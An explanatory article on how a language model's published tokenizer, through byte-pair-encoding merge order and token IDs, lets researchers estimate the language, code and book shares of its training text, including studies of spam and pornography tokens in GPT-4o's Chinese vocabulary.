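# What a Language Model's Tokenizer Reveals About Its Training Data and Hidden Capabilities

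## What is a tokenizer, and why does it keep traces of its training text?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model processes numbers rather than letters or words, so a much simpler program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into units called tokens and replaces each one with a number. The tokenizer also turns the numbers the model produces back into text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a sequence of bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text.

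Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model. An algorithm picks most of the tokens by counting which strings are frequent in some body of text, and the developers choose the rest. Outsiders can rarely see that text, because the companies with the strongest models treat their training data as a trade secret. But many of these companies publish their tokenizers, and a reader who understands how the algorithm counts strings can use the tokens to infer what was in the text. How much they can infer depends on the details of the algorithm.

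### Tokens, IDs and embeddings

A tokenizer's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens, each of which has a number called its token ID. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, token 290 is " the", with the space in front, and token 6602 is " token", so the model receives the phrase " the token" as the sequence 290, 6602. These examples come from Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), a blog post on text compression. This vocabulary, o200k, has about 200,000 entries. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-4o in 2024 and kept it for later models. A tokenizer splits longer or rarer words into pieces. For example, "encoding" typically becomes "encod" and "ing", according to *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the page for OpenAI's tokenizer software, which puts the average token at about four bytes.

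The model uses a token's ID only to look up that token's row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all the model's later calculations. Anthropic's tutorial *tokens and embeddings* shows "cat" as a list of 4,096 numbers beginning 0.031, −0.184, 0.772. With rows of that length, a vocabulary the size of o200k needs a table of about 800 million numbers. These numbers start at arbitrary values, and training adjusts the row for "cat" when "cat" appears in the training text. If a token never appears there, its row gains almost no information from training. This is the usual origin of glitch tokens, which make a model behave abnormally.

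### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Nearly all current language models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding (BPE). It was developed in 1994 to compress data, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch brought it into language processing in 2016. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail because its method for estimating the make-up of hidden data depends on BPE.

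Before counting anything, the program splits the text into words. The simplest rule is to cut at spaces, though most tokenizers also have rules for digits and punctuation. BPE can join pieces within a word but not across words, so "it is" cannot become a single token, no matter how common the phrase is. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can count as one "word" and become a single token.

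The program then breaks each word into bytes. The 256 possible byte values form the starting alphabet. Text in any script is stored as bytes, so the tokenizer can represent all of it, one byte at a time if necessary. English letters take one byte each, but a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three, so the tokenizer has to use up some of its joins to assemble single letters. The tokenizers of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral start from characters instead, and which characters they start from depends on the training text. Their developers set a threshold, usually about 99.95 per cent, for how much of the text these characters must cover, and rarer characters are broken into bytes.

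The algorithm then counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs and joins the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere it appears in the text. It updates the counts and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Each join is called a merge, and the ordered record of merges is the merge list.

A very small corpus can show the effect. Suppose the text contains 25 words: "cat" six times, "cap" five times, "tap" four times, and "zq", the username of one busy member of an internet forum, ten times. The letters are the starting alphabet. The counts are as follows.

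| Pair | Before merge 1 | Before merge 2 | Before merge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + a | **11** | – | – |
| z + q | 10 | **10** | – |
| a + p | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| a + t | 6 | – | – |
| t + a | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ca + t | – | 6 | **6** |
| ca + p | – | 5 | 5 |

The pair c + a occurs eleven times, in "cat" and "cap", so the algorithm merges it first. That changes the other counts. The pair a + p had nine occurrences, but five were in "cap", where the "a" is now part of the token "ca", so only the four in "tap" remain. The second merge is z + q, with ten occurrences, so the username becomes a single token before "cat" does. The third is ca + t, with six. If the developer stops there, the tokenizer encodes "cat" as one token, "cap" as two ("ca" and "p") and "tap" as three.

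BPE only counts occurrences, so it doesn't distinguish a word from a name, or a string that thousands of people use from one that a single person has posted thousands of times. Without the username in the corpus, ca + t would move up to second place, so the username affects the order of the list as well as its contents.

The position of z + q in the merge list also gives a rough estimate of how often the username appeared. An investigator who sees only the list, but knows from other text how often the three ordinary words occur, can work out that the username appeared between six and eleven times. If it had appeared more often, z + q would have been the first merge, and if it had appeared less often, ca + t would have come before z + q. Every merge in a real list sets similar bounds, and a list like GPT-4o's has almost 200,000 merges.

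After a fourth merge, ca + p, the pairs t + a and a + p each occur four times, so the software must break the tie by some fixed rule. Hayase and colleagues noticed that the software library behind the Llama and Gemma tokenizers breaks ties by length, so from about halfway down the list, the merges fall into groups ordered from short to long. Exact ties become rarer as a corpus grows, so it might be possible to infer from these groups how much text the developer used, though the team did not pursue the idea.

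### What outsiders can read from a vocabulary

The plainest evidence of what the training text contained is which strings have their own tokens. A token for "zq" means that "zq" was frequent in the text the developer used to build the tokenizer, and if "zq" hardly occurs outside one forum, that forum is the likely source. The absence of a token is weaker evidence, since a string can occur often and still not be frequent enough to get a token before merging stops.

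The order of the merges also shows which pairs were most frequent as the tokenizer was built. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to the line break after it. As Hayase and colleagues point out, this must have been the most frequent pair in the corpus once the first 51 merges were in place. A semicolon almost never ends a line in ordinary prose but ends most lines in programming languages such as Java and C, so the corpus must have held a great deal of code. In the list of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the same pair comes 25th, and the first merge joins two spaces, which programmers use to indent code. The list of GPT-2, an even older model, starts by joining a space and the letter "t", and its first fifty merges contain only spaces and the most common letter groups of English. GPT-4o's first fifty include byte sequences that make up parts of Devanagari, Cyrillic and Georgian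 letters.

A developer could keep the merge order private with little loss in the model's performance. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, note that the merge list contains more information than the set of tokens alone, since it also gives the order of the merges and the two parts of each token. They tested whether a trained model needs the list, using Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they shuffled the merges at random, the model's score on a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.245. But when they dropped the list and split each word from left to right, taking the longest token that fit each time, the model did about as well as before.

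The token IDs would still reveal the merge order. BPE tokenizers normally number their tokens in order of creation, and Hayase and colleagues note that this order is enough to rebuild the entire merge list. Applying all the earlier merges to a new token leaves two pieces, which are the pair it came from. In the toy corpus, the new tokens in order are "ca", "zq" and "cat". The first merge turns c-a-t into ca-t, so the third merge was ca + t. The numbering of o200k works the same way. The 256 bytes have the IDs 0 to 255, so " the", at 290, is the product of the 35th merge, which matches its position in the list that Hayase and colleagues print. To hide the order, a developer would have to renumber the vocabulary as well.

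Developers add some tokens by hand instead of deriving them from counts of the training text. These special tokens mark structure or call a function. In an example on Jain's page, a few lines of code extend GPT-4's vocabulary with two markers, one for the start of a message and one for its end, under the IDs 100264 and 100265. Such tokens are evidence of what a developer meant the model to do, but not of what was common in the text, so an investigator has to separate them from the learned tokens. Hand-added entries are not always at the end of the list. The first 1,395 merges in Gemma's list are all runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces, in an order that counting would not produce. Hayase and colleagues concluded that someone had added them by hand, and removed them before doing any calculation.

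### Why developers publish their tokenizers, and who does not

Developers of open-weights models, whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download, have to release the tokenizer too. The embedding table is useless to someone who does not know which row belongs to which token.

Companies release the tokenizers of closed models because customers pay by the token and want to know what a request will cost before they send it. OpenAI offers its tokenizers as free software under the name tiktoken, and recommends counting tokens in advance to estimate costs and to keep a request within the model's limits. According to Google's documentation page *Class LocalTokenizer*, customers can obtain the token IDs and the corresponding pieces of text for a Gemini model on their own computers. *Crate gemini_tokenizer*, an unofficial version of Google's software, lists the 262,144-token vocabulary of the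 open model Gemma 3 as the one used by Gemini models up to 3 Pro.

Anthropic is the main exception. It published the tokenizer for its first two Claude generations but has kept its tokenizers private since Claude 3, released in 2024. Schoemaker (2026), in *Anthropic Never Released Their Tokenizer. Here's What We Found Testing the Alternatives*, found that the Claude 4 tokenizers remained private in March 2026. Customers can still learn the cost of a request because Anthropic runs a service that counts the tokens in any message, but the service doesn't show where one token ends and the next begins.

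One can recover much of a tokenizer's vocabulary from token counts alone by testing many words. If adding a word to a message raises the count by one, the word is probably a single token. *ctok*, an unofficial package whose version 1.4.0 dates from November 2026, contains 48,813 entries for the vocabulary used from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6, and 15,283 for the one that replaced it in Opus 4.7. The package's counts matched Anthropic's on all 250 documents that its author had set aside for testing. Customers could also see the change of vocabulary. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the same text could now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

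Rando and Tramèr had earlier used a more direct method in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*. Claude 3 streamed its answers one token at a time, so they asked it to repeat a text and recorded where the breaks fell. Both methods recover which strings are tokens, but not the order in which they entered the vocabulary. Without that order, an investigator loses the evidence about how frequent the strings were in the training text, which is most of what a tokenizer can reveal about the make-up of that text.

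### Two bodies of text

All of this evidence concerns the tokenizer corpus, the text the developer used to build the tokenizer. The model learns from a different, far larger body of text, the pretraining corpus, so a finding about one corpus may not apply to the other.

The tokenizer's training text and the model's are usually related. A tokenizer compresses best the kind of text it was built on, so it makes sense to build it on a sample of the model's training data. Pickled ML describes the usual practice as fitting the vocabulary to "a slice of training data". Sawada and Goyal call the two corpora only "likely correlated", and that caution is right, because a developer doesn't have to draw the sample evenly, or from the pretraining corpus at all. In the toy example, the developer might build the tokenizer from the forum and then leave the forum out of the model's training data because its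 quality is too poor, but the vocabulary would still contain "zq".

Developers also reuse tokenizers, which further weakens the link between a model's vocabulary and its training data. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5's for GPT-4. Meta copied the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3 and added 27,744 of its own, as Hayase and colleagues discovered when they compared the lists. Most of Llama 3's vocabulary therefore reflects text that OpenAI collected. A vocabulary also stays fixed once training begins, so it can't reflect text gathered afterwards. For example, o200k has been public since May 2024, so it holds no trace of any later text OpenAI used for GPT-5.

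## How can the shares of languages, code and books be calculated?

The merge list of the toy corpus set bounds on how often one username had appeared. Hayase and colleagues combine a very large number of such bounds to estimate what share of the tokenizer corpus was English, French, Hindi or code, a task they call data mixture inference. This is possible because different kinds of text have different common pairs of tokens, so the order of the merges depends on how much of each kind the developer used.

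An investigator needs the merge list, a set of categories that together cover the corpus, and a sample of text from each category. The samples should resemble the developer's own text but need not contain it. The investigator also needs the rules the tokenizer uses to split text into words before merging. Developers can keep these rules private, but the team found the important ones easy to guess from the tokens.

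### From merges to inequalities

The investigator replays the developer's merges on each sample and counts the pairs before every step. Write αᵢ for the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ(p, t) for the rate at which pair p occurs in the sample of category i just before merge t. The rate of a pair in the whole corpus should then be the average of its rates in the categories, weighted by their shares. At step t the developer's software merged some pair m because no other pair was more frequent. So for every other pair p:

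Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p, t)

The samples give the rates, so only the shares are unknown. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each inequality rules out some combinations of shares, and the true combination should be among those that remain.

In a simple example, the corpus contains only English, with share a, and Python code, with share 1 − a. Four pairs are candidates for merging, and they occur at the following rates per 10,000 bytes. We assume for simplicity that merging one pair doesn't change the counts of the others.

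| Pair | Rate in English | Rate in Python | Rate in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 5 + 25a |
| B | 10 | 25 | 25 − 15a |
| C | 20 | 2 | 2 + 18a |
| D | 8 | 20 | 20 − 12a |

Suppose the merge list runs A, B, C, D. Since A came before B, 5 + 25a must be at least 25 − 15a, which gives a ≥ 0.5. B came before C, so 25 − 15a must be at least 2 + 18a, which gives a ≤ 0.70. C came before D, which raises the lower limit to 0.60, so English makes up between 60 and 70 per cent of the corpus. The remaining comparisons, such as A with D, don't narrow the range further. A real merge list provides so many comparisons that the range can shrink almost to a single value, even with a hundred categories.

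### Allowing for imperfect samples

Because samples never match the corpus exactly, the inequalities can contradict one another. Suppose the investigator's Python sample contains pair B at a rate of 15 instead of 25. The order of B and C now implies that a is at most 0.57, while the order of C and D still implies that it is at least 0.60, so no share satisfies both.

Hayase and colleagues therefore let the inequalities fail by a measured amount. They add a "slack" variable v(t) for each merge and another, v(p), for each pair, none of them negative:

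v(t) + v(p) + Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p, t)

With enough slack, any set of shares would satisfy the constraints, so the method looks for the shares that minimise the total slack, which is the sum of all the v(t) and all the v(p). The two sets of variables correct for two kinds of sampling error. If the pair merged at step t was more common in the corpus than in the samples, it will seem less common than several rivals at once, and a single v(t) makes up the difference against all of them. If some other pair p is too common in the samples, it will seem more common than the merged pair at many steps, and a single v(p) corrects for that.

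In the example with the faulty rate for B, the total slack is smallest at a = 0.60, where it is 0.8. At that share, B has a rate of 12 and C and D both have 12.8, so a slack of 0.8 on B's merge satisfies both comparisons. Although the investigator's rate for B was 40 per cent too low, the estimate moved only to the edge of the range that the correct rates allowed.

Minimizing a sum under linear inequalities is a linear program, a standard problem for which good software exists. This one is difficult because the number of inequalities grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even a program restricted to the early merges can have tens of billions of them. Almost all are useless, because most pairs are too rare to have come close to being merged.

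The program starts with no inequalities and a guess that all categories have equal shares. It checks which inequalities the guess breaks, adds only those, and solves the resulting small problem. The answer is a new guess, which may break other inequalities, so the cycle repeats. In the four-pair example with the correct rates, a first guess of 0.5 breaks only the inequality for C and D. The solver might then return 0.8, which breaks the one for B and C. With both in place, every answer it can return lies between 0.60 and 0.70 and breaks nothing, so the other four comparisons are never added. Leaving them out doesn't make the answer less accurate, because an answer that needs the least slack under a few of the inequalities and satisfies all the rest is also the best answer to the full problem.

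Counting also takes little compute, since one merge usually changes the counts of a few hundred pairs at most and the program stores only those changes. The program can check 30,000 merges in less than ten seconds, but a full solution for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

### Tests on known mixtures

To measure the method's accuracy, Hayase and colleagues built tokenizers from mixtures with known shares. The mixtures combined up to 112 natural languages, up to 30 programming languages, or five sources of mainly English text: web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code. For each setting, they drew the shares at random, trained 100 tokenizers on 10 gigabytes of text each, and then tried to recover the shares from the merge lists. They used up to a gigabyte of sample text per category, taken from the same collections as the training text.

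The team compared the method with random guessing and two simpler methods. The first estimates a category's share from the number of bytes per token, because a tokenizer should encode a category in fewer tokens if its training data contained a lot of that category. The second assigns every token in the vocabulary to the category where it is most frequent and counts the tokens in each. The table gives the results for mixtures of five categories. The team reported the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a result one unit lower means a mean squared error ten times smaller. The numbers in brackets convert this into a typical error in percentage points.

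| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | Text sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | −1.39 (20) | −1.39 (20) | −1.39 (20) |
| Bytes per token | −2.02 (10) | −2.54 (5) | −1.69 (14) |
| Counting tokens by category | −2.12 (9) | −1.92 (11) | −1.64 (15) |
| Linear program | −7.30 (0.02) | −6.46 (0.06) | −3.74 (1.3) |

With 10, 30 and 112 natural languages, the logarithm stayed between −7.66 and −7.73. Text sources were much harder because a novel and an encyclopedia article in English share most of their words and differ only in how often they use them, while French and Turkish share few words. An error of 1.3 points is still small for a share that averages 20 per cent, and neither simpler method was nearly as accurate. However, the method achieved this with samples from the same collections as the hidden text, which an investigator of a commercial tokenizer cannot arrange.

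### What the method found in commercial tokenizers

In 2024 the team applied the method to ten released tokenizers, using 111 languages other than English, four sources of English text, and code as a single category. Some of the merge lists needed cleaning first. Llama 3's, for instance, contained three ways of assembling " the", but the tokenizer could use only one. Software that converted the list from one format to another had added the other two. The estimates below are historical, since newer models have replaced all the ones that used these tokenizers, but OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for GPT-5.

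| Tokenizer | Year | Code (%) | Non-English text (%) | English books (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 62.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 2023 | 57.5 | 3.7 | 17.4 |
| Gemma | 2024 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 32.8 | 39.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3, added merges only | 2024 | 30.2 | 48.5 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 2024 | 18.3 | 46.6 | 9.6 |

Several of these results agree with what the developers had disclosed. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, and the estimated share of English is 99.1 per cent. Mistral said its early models handled English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, which are the five largest languages in the estimate for its first tokenizer.

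Nobody had described the tokenizer corpora of GPT-3.5 and the early Claude models, and Anthropic had disclosed very little about the latter. Code is estimated to make up more than half of each corpus. The Claude corpus had almost no non-English text, and Hayase and colleagues think this is why Anthropic built a new tokenizer for Claude 3, which it advertised as better at other languages. The non-English share rose from 3 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 39 per cent for GPT-4o. French, Russian and Spanish have the largest non-English shares for GPT-4o, at just under 3 per cent each, and 68 languages have at least 0.1 per cent. The estimate for Chinese is only 0.8 per cent.

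For Llama 3, the team analysed only the merges that Meta had added to GPT-3.5's list. Nearly half of the text used to learn those merges was in languages other than English, and Japanese, Russian and Turkish had the largest shares. Meta evidently wanted to fix the copied list's main weakness, its poor coverage of other languages. Mistral Nemo's largest languages after English were French, at 6.3 per cent, and Arabic, at 4.8 per cent. Gemma's vocabulary was a subset of the one Google used for Gemini at the time. If Google made it by cutting off the end of the Gemini list, as the team thought likely, the estimate for Gemma would also apply to that generation of Gemini.

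The method estimates shares of the corpus, so it can't show whether the amount of code or text rose or fell. Code's share fell from 63 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, but OpenAI may have used just as much code if GPT-4o's corpus was larger. The method also measures shares in bytes, and Hindi letters take up more bytes than English ones. Hindi's 1.4 per cent of the GPT-4o corpus therefore holds about as many letters as English text making up half a per cent of it would.

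Hayase's doctoral dissertation, *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (2026), covers the same ten tokenizers and no newer ones. According to Hayase, the estimates are still, in many cases, the only public information about the text these tokenizers were trained on. Such estimates can't be made for newer Claude vocabularies because outsiders do not know their merge order.

Sawada and Goyal describe merge lists as a possible target for attackers. A developer would have to withhold the list and renumber the tokens to defeat the method. Reordering a published list would help little, because only merges that do not interfere with one another can safely swap places, and the investigator could compare groups of merges instead of single ones.

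### When the samples do not match

Hayase and colleagues tested how accurate the estimates are when the samples differ from the corpus. They trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages, but took the pair counts from Wikipedia in the same languages. The typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for random guessing (the logarithm of the squared error rose from −7.66 to −3.53). Beyond a certain sample size, adding more Wikipedia text made the estimates worse.

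The estimates for commercial models must contain some mismatch of this kind, because the team's samples came from public collections of web pages, books and code, and no company is likely to have used exactly those. A web sample probably resembles a company's web data more than Wikipedia does, so the error may be smaller than 1.7 points. Even an error several times that size would not overturn the large findings, such as GPT-3.5's 63 per cent code, but a much smaller one could make a figure like the 0.3 per cent for Czech in GPT-4o unreliable.

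If the investigator overlooks a category, such as film subtitles, the method has to count that text as something else, because the shares must add up to 1. In a test with 112 languages, the team withheld between 1 and 50 of them from the solver. The estimates for the remaining languages got worse as the withheld share grew, but they stayed much better than guesses.

Tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes are also harder to analyse. For 100 such tokenizers, each trained on ten languages, the average result was −4.09, or a typical error of 0.9 points. The team suspects that large writing systems are the cause. Text in a language with thousands of characters is divided among many rare pairs, so its merges come late in the list, and this test used only the first 3,000 merges. Gemma and the original Llama and Mistral tokenizers start from characters, so their figures are less certain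 than those for the GPT models.

Won, Yoo and colleagues (2026) provide an indirect check on one language, Hungarian, in *TREX*, a study of how to choose a good mixture of languages for a new tokenizer. For comparison, they trained tokenizers on the language shares they attributed to GPT-4o and Llama 3, then measured how many tokens each needed relative to OpenAI's real GPT-4o tokenizer. Their tokenizers had vocabularies of 200,000 tokens for just 19 languages, so they should have compressed those languages better than OpenAI's. On web text, the tokenizer trained on the GPT-4o shares did so for 18 of the 19, but it needed 20 per cent more tokens than OpenAI's for Hungarian.

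Hayase and colleagues also estimated Hungarian's share in GPT-4o at 0.0 per cent. That is probably too low, because OpenAI's tokenizer could hardly handle Hungarian so well if its corpus had contained almost none. The tokenizer with Llama 3's shares did just as badly on Hungarian, and the estimate there was also 0.0. An auditor who wants to show that a developer neglected a language should therefore not rely on a zero from the linear program alone. Counting the tokens the language needs is a simple second test.

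### Why did every tokenizer seem to contain books?

The estimates for books surprised the team. The estimated share was between 7 and 26 per cent for all ten tokenizers, including some whose developers had not mentioned books. The clearest case is GPT-2, where the method attributed 15.4 per cent to books although OpenAI had collected the training text from web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to. OpenAI did find some books in that collection when it checked, and Hayase and colleagues suggest that there were more than it realised. They propose that developers of the other tokenizers may have favoured books because books use more standard vocabulary than the web.

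A mismatch between the samples and the corpus could produce the same result. Pages that people recommend on a forum are likely to include many carefully edited essays and news reports, whereas the team's web sample came from a general crawl. If edited prose is closer to a book than to the average web page, the solver will count some of it as books. Text sources were the hardest categories to separate even with perfectly matched samples. This kind of error would also skew the estimates for every tokenizer in the same direction, which is the pattern the team found.

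The method can apparently still detect books when there are many. The highest book figure, 26.3 per cent, belongs to GPT-NeoX, an open model whose tokenizer was trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile contains a large set of books, and the research team's own sample included the same set, so the match was unusually good. The 7 per cent figure for GPT-4o does not show that OpenAI used books at all, and anyone who wants to cite it in a copyright dispute would need other evidence.

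### Tests by other researchers

In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the linear program against their own method, which estimates each token's frequency from its ID and then adds up the frequencies by category. Their hidden corpora contained equal shares of either four languages or four kinds of text. On their measure of relative error, the linear program was off by 9.1 per cent for languages and 15.1 per cent for kinds of text, while their own method was off by about 3 and 5 per cent. The linear program overestimated the shares of English, French and web pages, and underestimated those of Chinese and Japanese.

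These errors are far larger than those in the original experiments, but the conditions were also less favourable. Zhang and colleagues deliberately took their known and hidden texts from different collections. In one category, the known text was Wikipedia and the hidden text was a set of books, a severe mismatch. Someone investigating a commercial tokenizer faces conditions more like these than like the original ones, so the larger errors are a better guide to the accuracy they can expect.

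The team also tested both methods on a real tokenizer from SmolLM, an open model whose developers released its training text. About 87 per cent of that text is educational web pages, 11 per cent comes from a second collection, Cosmopedia, and 1.6 per cent is Python code. The linear program's error was 9.1 per cent and the rival method's was about 6 per cent. This check is impossible for the tokenizers of ChatGPT or the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, because their developers have not released the training text. The rival method may well be better, but so far only its inventors have compared the two.

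Neither method can show that a developer used one particular dataset. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) argue that merge order reflects the broad make-up of a corpus, while a single dataset leaves traces mainly in rare tokens.

### Estimating the model's own training data

All these figures describe the tokenizer corpus. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead try to estimate the make-up of the pretraining corpus, using only text the model writes. They give the model neutral prompts and use a separate program, a classifier, to sort the output into categories such as code, books and web pages. The classifier makes mistakes, such as taking C++ for C, so they first measure on labelled text how often it mistakes each category for each of the others. They then look for the shares that, given those error rates, would produce a result closest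 to the one observed. The approach assumes that the code a model writes resembles the code it learned from, even if the model writes more or less of it.

Luo and colleagues tested this on open models with documented training data by measuring the overlap between the estimated and documented shares. An overlap of 95 per cent means that 5 per cent of the total is in the wrong category. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94 to 95 per cent for three models and 79 per cent for a fourth. It fell to 62 to 66 per cent with 17 categories, and to 30 per cent with 87 programming languages. The linear program handled 112 natural languages with almost no loss of accuracy, at least with well-matched samples, so a tokenizer is the better source for fine distinctions between natural languages.

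The two approaches can disagree about broad categories. Two of the models with an overlap of about 95 per cent were versions of the original Llama, so the model's output supports Meta's account of its training data. But the linear program, applied to Llama's tokenizer, gives a far larger share of books than Meta reported. Either Meta built the tokenizer from different text than it used to train the model, as Hayase and colleagues suspect, or the linear program overestimated the share of books.

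## What do the Chinese spam tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary show?

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary, o200k. The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. Only three were phrases from everyday conversation. The others were about gambling or pornography, and the longest advertised free pornographic videos, as the journalist Zeyi Yang reported in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024).

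The Chinese spam phrases must have been frequent in the tokenizer corpus, because BPE creates tokens by counting and no developer would choose these. It is much harder to work out how frequent they were and whether GPT-4o itself learned from the same text.

### Why spam turns into long tokens

The tokens probably come from advertising that spammers insert into content farms, and sometimes into other people's legitimate sites, so that search engines will index it. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a page on the US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese pornography site. The pornography site's name appears in at least five o200k tokens.

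*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar page in mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. The page is from a Chinese news site and is mostly ordinary news, with spam at the beginning and end. The name of one lottery game, which is also an o200k token, appears 67 times on the page. A filter that judges pages as a whole could easily let such a page through.

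BPE can turn a whole Chinese phrase into one token if the phrase recurs often enough. Spammers copy the same phrases onto thousands of pages, while ordinary writers rarely repeat a phrase of eight or ten characters exactly. The longest tokens are therefore disproportionately spam, and a list of them makes the vocabulary look worse than it is overall.

OpenAI's previous vocabulary, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did not have this problem. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the older vocabulary's longest Chinese tokens were common terms such as "life cycles" and "auto-generation". But that vocabulary came from a corpus with very little non-English text, so few long Chinese phrases of any kind can have been frequent enough to become tokens.

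The o200k tokens in some other languages appear free of spam. Deedy Das, an investor who had worked on Google's search engine, checked the longest tokens in Hindi and Bengali and found words such as "Prime Minister" and "university". Das suspects that websites in these languages are mostly news and attract few spammers. A user on X reported gambling and pornography tokens in Korean, but nobody seems to have counted them.

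### How many of the tokens are spam?

Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count of polluted Chinese tokens, which they define as tokens whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. They sort these tokens into five classes: adult content, online gambling, unofficial online games, online video, and anomalous phrases. Twelve native speakers, six of them with doctorates, labelled the Chinese tokens in o200k.

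Many of the phrases look harmless. One token means "green grass" but is also the name of a well-known pornographic app. So when the labellers were unsure about a token, they searched Google for the exact phrase and marked the token as adult content or gambling if at least three of the first five results were of that kind.

Of the roughly 1,660 tokens with more than two Chinese characters, the team labelled 773 (46.6 per cent) as polluted. Of these, 459 relate to gambling, 219 to adult content, 47 to online video and 14 to games, and the other 34 are anomalous phrases.

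Zhang and colleagues' online version puts gambling and pornography at more than 40 per cent of the long tokens, but their version in the EMNLP conference proceedings puts them at more than 23 per cent. The lower figure matches the share of polluted tokens among all 3,920 Chinese tokens in the labelled dataset, which includes shorter ones. The share of polluted tokens falls from almost all of Cai's 100 to about half of the long tokens and about a quarter of the whole set.

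To examine other developers' vocabularies, the team trained a language model on these labels and gave it the top ten Google results for each token. The table shows the findings for tokens longer than two characters.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.0 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25 |
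| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |

Even the small counts outside OpenAI are probably too high, because the detector flagged many ordinary phrases. Gemma's only flagged token means "of the game". The "adult" tokens in DeepSeek's vocabulary include the words for "sex life" and "sexual disease", and GLM-4's list includes the name of a mainstream video service. Llama 3's 5.8 per cent is six tokens out of about a hundred. The human labels for o200k are also partly subjective, and the labellers were told that no label was absolutely correct. But gambling and pornography make up 678 of the 773 tokens, so stricter rules for the other classes would change the total little.

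The two Chinese developers' vocabularies in the table contain very little spam, although Qwen's has about three times as many long Chinese tokens as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's has about six times as many. A developer can evidently build a large Chinese vocabulary with little spam by cleaning the text or choosing better sources.

### From a token's ID to its frequency

The 773 phrases could have come from a small or large part of OpenAI's Chinese data, since the number of tokens doesn't measure the amount of text. The token IDs are more informative because BPE creates the most frequent tokens first and numbers them in that order.

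Zhang and colleagues start from Zipf's law, an observation about natural language: the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. If a token's ID serves as its rank, its frequency F should follow

F = C / IDᵇ, or log F = log C − b · log ID

where C and b are constants and b is close to 1. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the second form is a straight line sloping down.

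The token for "green grass", the name of a pornographic app, has the ID 56,167, and the token for Donald Trump's Chinese name has the ID 161,031. If b is 1, meaning that a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its ID, the app's name would have occurred almost three times as often as Trump's in the tokenizer corpus.

Real tokens scatter widely around the line, partly because an ID reflects how often a pair occurred when BPE merged it, and later merges can use up those occurrences. In the toy corpus of the first section, "ca" was the first merge, with eleven occurrences. Once "cat" and "cap" are also tokens, the tokenizer never uses "ca" on its own in that corpus, so it has the lowest ID of any merged token but a frequency of zero in the tokenized text.

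The team's method, PoCTrace, accounts for the spread by fitting three lines to the cloud. The investigator trains a BPE tokenizer on a public corpus, counts every token, and fits the lines with quantile regression. Quantile regression penalises errors unequally so that a chosen share of the points falls below each line. For a line with 90 per cent of the points below it, a point above the line is penalised nine times as heavily as a point the same distance below. PoCTrace uses a median line for its best estimate, and lines near the bottom and top of the cloud as bounds.

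The investigator then applies these lines to a vocabulary whose corpus is hidden. To test this step, Zhang and colleagues added Chinese web pages, some of them polluted, to four public corpora and checked whether the polluted tokens' true frequencies fell between bounds taken from another corpus. They did in at least 96 per cent of cases for three of the corpora, but in only 60 to 69 per cent for Dolma. Because the bounds are designed to enclose nearly the whole cloud, even the better results don't show that PoCTrace can estimate a single token's frequency precisely.

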